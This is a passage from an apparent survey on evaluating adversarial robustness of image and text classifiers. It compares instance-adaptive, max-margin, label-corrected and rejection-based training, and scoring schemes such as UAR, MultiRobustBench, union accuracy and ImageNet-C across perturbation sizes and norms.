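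Both methods end at one chosen size, so they optimize robust accuracy at that size, even though robustness there may be undesirable. The last network in the table loses 54 points of clean accuracy to reach 16% robust accuracy at 32/255, where a constant classifier would score 10%. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues raised robust accuracy at 0.4 from 15% to 90%. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-edited digits imply that a classifier that agrees with people could reach only about 12% at that size.

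Shaeiri and colleagues trained networks that seemed to resist perturbations of 0.5 or more. This robustness can't be real, because at 0.5 an adversary can turn every MNIST image the same uniform grey.

### A separate size for each image

A perturbation size that is too large for one image may be too small for another. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 bird that small changes can turn into a deer, and a deer that still looks like a deer after much larger changes. The paper's objective is that of ordinary adversarial training, except that each training image xᵢ has its own limit εᵢ on the perturbation size.

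After a warm-up at one common size, the method updates each limit once per epoch:

1. Attack the image at εᵢ + γ, where γ is a small fixed amount. If the network still labels it correctly, aim for εᵢ + γ.
2. Otherwise, attack at εᵢ. If the label is correct, keep εᵢ.
3. If both attacks succeed, aim for εᵢ − γ.
4. Move εᵢ only part of the way to the new value, to smooth out chance results.

For example, suppose an image's limit is 8/255, γ is 2/255, and each update moves the limit one tenth of the way to the tested size. If the network still classifies the image correctly at 10/255, the new limit is 8.2/255. If the network mislabels an image even without a perturbation, it trains on the unperturbed image.

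On CIFAR-10, this raised an 18-layer network's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 42.4% to 41.2%, compared with training at a fixed 8/255. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at each fixed size from 1/255 to 8/255, and none matched this combination. On ImageNet, they compared their method only with training at 16/255:

| ImageNet training | Tested at 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
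|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate sizes | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

Training with separate sizes ranks higher under any rule that puts small perturbations first. It also ranks higher by area under the accuracy curve up to 16/255, with an average accuracy of 49.7% against 47.0%, but its accuracy at 16/255 is 13 points lower. Both curves are higher than they would be in an ordinary test because the attacks had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

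The limits come from the network's mistakes. An image may get a small εᵢ because it is ambiguous, or only because the network hasn't yet learned to handle it, and the method requires less robustness in either case. The Voronoi cells that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used avoid this problem because they don't depend on the network.

### Maximising the minimum distance directly

*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method that Ding and colleagues proposed, as another form of instance-adaptive training. MMA training starts from the minimum distance d(x) itself. Its objective is

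minimise over θ: the sum over correctly labelled images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β × the sum over mislabelled images of the ordinary loss.

The first sum penalizes each distance d that is below a chosen limit, d_max. Since max(0, d_max − d) equals d_max − min(d, d_max), reducing this sum raises the average of min(d, d_max). That average is the area under the robustness curve up to d_max, so MMA training optimizes the area rule almost directly.

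The distance d(x) from an image to the nearest point where the label changes has no simple formula for a neural network, but Ding and colleagues proved that a trainer can increase it by lowering the loss at that point. This is the same as adversarial training with ε set to the image's current d(x).

To see why ε has to match, suppose an image's minimum distance is 2. Let M(s) be the largest lead any wrong label can get over the correct one under perturbations of size up to s. M is negative for s below 2 and zero at 2.

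- **ε = 2.** A training step that lowers M(2) makes it negative. No perturbation of size 2 or less then causes a mistake, so the minimum distance must have grown.
- **ε = 3.** A step might lower M(3) from 1 to 0.5 and still leave M reaching zero at 1.5. The loss has improved, but the minimum distance has shrunk.
- **ε = 1.** A step might lower M(1) from −1 to −1.5, after which M could rise more steeply and reach zero at 1.8.

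Training at too small a size increases a lower bound on the minimum distance, while training at too large a size only increases an upper bound. The lower bound is the size at which M reaches its old value of −1. Ding and colleagues use this difference to explain why it helps to start with a small ε and raise it gradually.

MMA training runs PGD on each correctly labelled image at that image's stored size, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the predicted label changes. The distance to that point becomes the image's new stored size. If this distance is less than d_max, the network trains on that point. Ding and colleagues also gave unperturbed images a third of the weight, because without them the loss became so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

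They measured the distances on 500 CIFAR-10 training images under ℓ2. The minimum distance was below 0.05 for 37.8% of these images after training at a fixed size of 2.5, and for 20.4% after MMA training. Training at the fixed size had barely changed the distances of many fragile images, while increasing those of some robust ones beyond 2.5.

Under ℓ∞, they tested networks at zero and at eight sizes up to 32/255. The last column averages all nine results, so it approximates the area:

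| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 30.5% |

MMA training gives a higher average than PGD training at either size, and its clean accuracy is close to that of the 8/255 network. A published TRADES network has an even higher average, although TRADES trains at a single size. Using a better loss was therefore more effective than targeting the area directly.

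The advantage over PGD training is also doubtful. Ding and colleagues tested their networks with a combination of hundreds of PGD attacks, including many made on other networks, but *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA-trained networks were no more robust than networks given standard adversarial training under stronger attacks such as AutoAttack.

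### Correcting the labels at large sizes

Gradual schedules make training at large sizes possible, but clean accuracy still falls sharply. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, blame the labels. At 16/255, an attack can make a CIFAR-10 frog look partly like a deer, and ordinary adversarial training still demands the answer "frog". They found that this can make training at 16/255 counterproductive even for tests at 16/255:

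| Method and training size | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

For TRADES, the smaller training size is better in every column. For PGD, training at the larger size raises accuracy by 11 points at 16/255 but lowers it by 16 points on clean images.

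Their alternative, oracle-aligned adversarial training, raises the size linearly to 16/255 and trains in the usual way up to 12/255. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of perturbed image:

- **Images whose class may have changed.** The method attacks the image at a reference size of at least 16/255, then shrinks the perturbation to the current size. The target is a blend of the network's predictions for the original image and for the more strongly perturbed one.
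- **Images that should look the same.** The attack includes a penalty for perceptual difference, as measured by another neural network, and the target is the prediction for the original image.

Suppose the network gives "frog" 90% and "deer" 5% on the original image, and 20% and 70% on the strongly perturbed version. With weights of 0.8 on the original prediction and 0.2 on the perturbed one, the target is 76% frog and 18% deer. Training therefore no longer pushes the network towards full confidence on an ambiguous image. But the target uses the network's prediction in place of a person's judgement, so training may also reinforce some of the network's mistakes.

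Addepalli and colleagues report better results than PGD training and TRADES on CIFAR-10 at perturbation sizes 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255 they relied on attacks that don't use gradients, because gradient attacks on robust networks tend to change what the picture shows. Avoiding gradient attacks makes the test fairer to a network whose prediction changes when the true class does, but also weaker. The method aims for robust accuracy at two fixed sizes, and perturbations at the larger size count only if they preserve the class.

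### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A classifier can also decline to answer. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz et al., 2019) introduced a form of adversarial training that lowers the network's confidence on perturbed images, so that a threshold can reject them.

As *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) explains, the target label depends on the size of the perturbation. With K classes, it is

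λ(δ) × (the correct label) + (1 − λ(δ)) × (1/K for every label),

where λ falls from 1 for an unperturbed image to 0 at size ε and beyond. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the target is 55% for the correct label and 5% for each of the others. At ε, every label gets 10%. When the network is in use, it rejects any input whose most probable label falls below the chosen threshold.

Ordinary adversarial training does not train the network on perturbations larger than ε. This method trains the network to give uncertain predictions at ε, and this uncertainty tends to continue at larger sizes. Stutz and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations and found better protection against larger ones than ordinary adversarial training gives, along with higher clean accuracy. They tested the network with seven attacks, adapted to find high-confidence mistakes. The uncertainty is not guaranteed to extend to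 every larger perturbation, so the evidence depends on how well those attacks find such mistakes.

The method suits a version of the area rule that counts rejecting a perturbed image as a success. Under the usual definition of robust accuracy, only the correct label counts, and the classifier could score badly even at perturbation sizes below ε, because training already lowers its confidence there. Which definition is appropriate depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person checks rejected images, an attack that triggers a rejection causes a delay rather than an error. If the system has to act at once, an adversary can disable it by making it reject images, without ever causing a wrong label.

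## Comparing sizes across norms, corruptions and kinds of data

A robustness curve needs a scale of perturbation sizes, but different kinds of perturbation have no common unit. An adversary might alter every pixel slightly, alter a few pixels a lot, or warp the whole picture. Anyone who wants to rank classifiers across several kinds of perturbation has to decide which sizes of one kind correspond to which sizes of another.

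### Why an ℓ2 size has no ℓ∞ equivalent

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 rules out the longest of these changes, but it lets the adversary move a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times 8/255. So each limit allows changes that the other forbids. There are several ways to match the two, and they give very different answers:

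| Way of matching an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| Largest ℓ2 ball inside the ℓ∞ region | 0.03 |
| ℓ2 ball with the same volume | 0.84 |
| Smallest ℓ2 ball around the ℓ∞ region | 1.74 |

An exact conversion exists for a linear classifier with weights w. Risse and colleagues proved that its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of ε equals its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 size of cε, where c = ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ℓ2 curve is therefore the ℓ∞ curve stretched along the size axis by a factor of c. But c depends on the weights, so two classifiers' curves can stretch by different amounts, and curves that cross in one norm may not cross in the other.

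For example, suppose classifier A uses the sign of x₁ and classifier B uses the sign of x₁ + x₂. For A, c is 1, and for B it is √2. Two positive inputs have these minimum distances:

| Input | A, ℓ2 | B, ℓ2 | A, ℓ∞ | B, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 2.83 | 3 | 2 |

A dominates B under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2, B is more robust at size 1.1 and A at size 2.9. Risse and colleagues give a similar example, in which the curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. Anyone claiming that one classifier dominates another therefore has to name the norm.

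The same thing happens with neural networks. Risse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one with margin regularisation and adversarial training for an ℓ2 size of 0.1, the other with universal margin regularisation. The first was more robust at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255, but the second was more robust at an ℓ2 size of 0.1, even though the first had been trained for that size.

Risse and colleagues recommend choosing sizes based on the data, and measured the distances between images with different labels. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest distances were 0.27 under ℓ∞, 3.61 under ℓ2 and 130.77 under ℓ1. RobustBench's two limits are roughly equal by this standard, since an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 is 12% of the smallest distance and an ℓ2 size of 0.5 is 14%. But researchers don't keep to such a standard. For example, *S2O* (2026) tests networks against three norms at once, and pairs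 an ℓ1 size of 12 (9% of the smallest distance) with ℓ∞ sizes of both 2/255 (3%) and 8/255 (12%). The smallest distance is also an unstable unit, because adding images to the sample can reduce it but not increase it. Yang and colleagues found a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 in the full training set.

### Calibrating sizes by difficulty

Distances between classes are no help with an attack such as simulated fog, whose size is a setting in a piece of software. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed measuring how hard each size is for a network that has trained against that attack. Their score, called UAR, compares the network under test with this specialist:

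UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies at the same sizes).

Specialist accuracy at each size is the highest accuracy that a fixed architecture reaches at that size through adversarial training against the attack. Kang and colleagues start from the largest size that barely lowers specialist accuracy and stop where it drops below 25% or where people can no longer recognise the images. They repeatedly double the size between these limits, then keep the six sizes whose specialist accuracies best match those for ℓ∞.

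One example is the Gabor attack, which covers an image with striped noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kang and colleagues chose from ten sizes between 6.25 and 3,200. The last column shows an invented network to be scored.

| ℓ∞ size | ℓ∞ specialist | Gabor size | Gabor specialist | Invented network under Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 84.6% | 6.25 | 84.0% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 82.1% | 12.5 | 79.8% | 72% |
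| 4/255 | 76.2% | 25 | 79.8% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 66.9% | 400 | 66.2% | 20% |
| 16/255 | 40.1% | 800 | 44.7% | 8% |
| 32/255 | 12.9% | 1,600 | 14.6% | 2% |

A Gabor perturbation of size 400 corresponds to an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 in the sense that the two are about equally hard for their respective specialists. The network's accuracies add up to 242 and the Gabor specialists' to 369.1, so the network's UAR is 66.

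For one attack, the denominator is the same for every network, so UAR ranks networks by their average accuracy over the six sizes. Because the sizes are closer together at the small end, small perturbations get more weight than they would in the area under the curve. The denominator matters when Kang and colleagues average UAR over six attacks into an overall score, mUAR. An average accuracy of 30% gives a UAR of 51 against their JPEG attack, which perturbs the compressed form of an image, but 40 against Fog, because specialists resist Fog better than JPEG.

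Kang and colleagues found that training harder against ℓ∞ eventually reduced robustness to the other attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

The network trained at 16/255 has the best ℓ∞ score in the table, but two others have a higher mUAR. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 alone and raised the best mUAR only to 50.9.

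The range of sizes matters as much as the normalisation. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the same work, warns that too narrow a range can reverse the conclusions. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, an ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic, an attack that warps the image, until they tried larger sizes.

In a 2023 rewrite under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues dropped most of this procedure. They use eight attacks at one size each and report the plain average accuracy, without dividing by the accuracy of specialists. They offer low, medium and high settings but report mainly the medium one, after checking with human subjects that it preserves what the pictures show. The new score is easier to compute and read, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes with perturbation size. It also depends on eight hand-picked sizes, and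 attacks that defeat nearly every network do little to distinguish between networks.

The new score still ranks networks differently from ℓ∞ accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 had 38.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ at 4/255 and averaged 10.0% on the eight attacks. A version trained for ℓ2 had 34.1% and 13.9%, respectively. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, had 0% and 19.2%, though it is a much larger network and was trained on more images.

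### Nine attacks at twenty strengths

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison with specialists to 180 tests. It runs nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths, on 16 CIFAR-10 models. The attacks include ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, colour shifts and small movements of pixels. For each test, it divides the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained against the same attack. One leaderboard ranks models by the average of these ratios, the other by the lowest.

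Averaging ratios is not the same as dividing sums, which is what UAR does. Here is an invented case with two strengths of one attack:

| Model | Weak attack | Strong attack | Ratio of sums | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| A | 80% | 5% | 94 | 75 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 89 | 94 |

The ratio of sums ranks A first because A scores ten points higher than B under the weak attack and only five points lower under the strong one. The average of ratios ranks B first because those five points are half of the specialist's score under the strong attack. MultiRobustBench's rule therefore gives more weight to strong attacks, where specialists do badly.

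The highest average score was 67.76, for a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. A model trained only on ℓ2 perturbations, with a million extra synthetic images, came close with 65.44. But the highest worst-case score was just 3.30, and the top three models by worst-case score ranked fourth to sixth by average score.

The leader's score of 3.30 means some attack leaves the model with less than 3.3% accuracy. A constant classifier keeps 10% accuracy, so its worst-case score would be at least 10, three times the leader's. The worst-case leaderboard is good evidence that every model tested has a serious weakness, but it is a poor guide to which model is best.

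Dai and colleagues also measure how suddenly accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. They define difficulty as the specialist's error, which puts all attacks on one scale, whatever their units. The result, called the stability constant, is hard to compare across models. According to the MultiRobustBench website, it should be used mainly for models trained on the same perturbations.

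### Trade-offs between kinds of perturbation

Better training might seem able to produce one model that matches every specialist. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some data this is impossible. They used the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. In the version with 100 weak features that each lean by 0.3, the two familiar classifiers have these robust accuracies:

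| Classifier | ℓ∞, size 0.6 | ℓ1, size 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Averaging | 0.1% | 99.7% | 49.9% |

An ℓ1 adversary can concentrate its whole perturbation on reversing the strong feature, while an ℓ∞ adversary can make every weak feature favour the wrong label. A positive input after the ℓ∞ attack then looks just like a negative input after the ℓ1 attack. Whichever label a classifier gives such inputs, it is wrong about one of the two, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is what always giving the same label achieves.

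On CIFAR-10 the conflict was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network for an ℓ∞ size of 4/255 and another for an ℓ1 size of 2,000/255. Under its own attack, the first kept 71.0% accuracy and the second 66.2%. They trained a third network on the more damaging of the two attacks for each image. Its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, was 61.1%. Without any trade-off, it could have been expected to reach at most 66.2%. On MNIST, a network trained on three norms had only about 50% union accuracy, partly because its training had hidden the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks needed.

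Union accuracy doesn't need a weight for each attack, but it still depends on the perturbation sizes. It can't exceed accuracy under the hardest attack, so if one norm's ε is large enough, the ranking depends on that norm alone. Union accuracy can also overstate robustness to an adversary who mixes attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.7% when the adversary had to choose either ℓ∞ noise or a small rotation, but 56.0% when the adversary could split the allowance between them.

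Recent work reduces the trade-off by sending different inputs to different parts of a network. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start with an ℓ1-trained network and an ℓ∞-trained one, and find a path of intermediate weights between them. Networks near either end are best at resisting attacks in that end's norm, while some in the middle do better under ℓ2. They turn several points on the path into specialists within one network and train it to choose among them for each input. Because an adversary might steer an image to the wrong specialist, they exclude specialists that are too weak against the other norms. Union accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier method by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a 100-class ImageNet subset.

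### Attacks that arrive one after another

Designers may also learn about new attacks only after they release a model. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 perturbations and then briefly on StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly. After the second round of training, the network's accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

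They reduced this forgetting with a penalty on the distance between a network's scores for an original image and for its perturbed version. With the penalty in both stages, ℓ2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. They went on to add ℓ∞ perturbations and then ReColor, which shifts colours. This table gives union accuracy over the attacks known at each stage:

| Further training on | ℓ2 and StAdv | Plus ℓ∞ | Plus ReColor |
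|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack | 41.1% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 55.0% | **36.7%** | 19.2% |
| One sampled attack per batch, with penalty | **55.8%** | 35.7% | 34.9% |
| Worst known attack for each image | 51.3% | 35.2% | **36.0%** |

A different method leads at each stage, and the leader at the second stage loses almost half its union accuracy at the third. These are single runs with leads of about a point, so the exact winners mean little, but that drop is too large to dismiss. Training from scratch on all four attacks gave 37.4%, slightly better than any row, and took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the sampled-attack method.

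### Graded corruptions

Fog, blur and sensor noise also vary in severity, though no adversary produces them. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they add up a classifier's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The mean corruption error is the average of these 15 ratios, so AlexNet scores 100% and lower scores are better.

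This is the same kind of ratio as UAR, with AlexNet in place of the specialists, and the choice of reference can decide the ranking. Suppose there are only two corruptions, and the five error rates add up as follows:

| Classifier | Noise | Fog | Plain mean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 400 | 200 | 60% | 100% |
| A | 200 | 160 | 36% | 65% |
| B | 280 | 100 | 38% | 60% |

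A makes fewer errors overall, but B has the better score because AlexNet's error rate is lower under fog, which makes each error under fog count for more.

A plot of accuracy against severity resembles a robustness curve, and one can check it for dominance or average it, but the severity levels are only ranks. The step from level 1 to level 2 may differ in size from the step from level 4 to level 5, and level 3 fog may not be equivalent to level 3 blur. A classifier can also get an image wrong at level 2 and right at level 3, because no adversary can reuse the smaller change at the higher level. The average accuracy across levels is therefore not a mean minimum distance.

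Robustness to random corruptions and robustness to adversaries overlap only partly. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, a training method that mixes random alterations of each picture without using an adversary. It raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2, still far below the 50.7 from ℓ2 adversarial training.

Adversarial training can even make large natural-looking changes more dangerous. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, altered pictures by changing the internal values of an image generator. Changes to its early layers affect coarse features such as an object's shape, and changes to its late layers affect fine texture. They measured the average size of change needed to make each ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label:

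| Classifier | Early layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 adversarial training | 33 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 29 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

Sizes are comparable only within a column. The two adversarially trained networks rank first for fine changes and last for coarse ones. They are level with EfficientNet when the adversary can use every layer, so the results in that column alone would not show this difference.

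### Edits and costs

Data without pixel values need another measure of perturbation size. An attacker trying to get a malicious PDF past a detector has to keep the file working, and removing content could damage it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore measured size by the number of keywords the attacker added when they tested PDF detectors in 2013. For a sentence, the natural measure is the number of words changed.

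A robustness curve requires only a minimum perturbation size for each input, so it also works for data such as text, where size can be the number of edits. Counting edits makes the curve simpler, because it can change only at whole numbers and a finite grid captures all of it. The smallest sizes can also be easier to check exactly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 200,000 versions that differ in one word, few enough to test them all. About 19 billion versions differ in two words, so for two or more edits researchers usually need attacks and certificates again.

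Dominance, area and lexicographic order all work on such a curve, but the ranking depends on how much effort each edit takes. Suppose an attacker can get any malicious file past detector A by adding ten keywords, and past detector B by rewriting two pieces of code. If a rewrite takes as much effort as adding three keywords, evading B takes the effort of six keywords and evading A takes that of ten, so A dominates. If a rewrite takes as much effort as adding eight keywords, evading B takes the effort of 16 and B dominates. The effort each edit takes varies with the attacker's skills, so which detector is better depends on the attacker.

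Two of the rules also need adjusting. Some files may be impossible to disguise with the allowed edits, which makes their minimum perturbation size infinite, so the area needs an upper limit. A detector that flags every file is impossible to evade, so it would rank first on a curve drawn only for malicious files. Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate prevents this.

The case for putting the smallest perturbations first is weaker for text than for images. Changing every pixel by 1/255 almost never alters what a picture shows, but adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. A classifier that kept its label after every one-word edit would get such reviews wrong, so evaluators have to identify the edits that preserve meaning before they can draw the curve.
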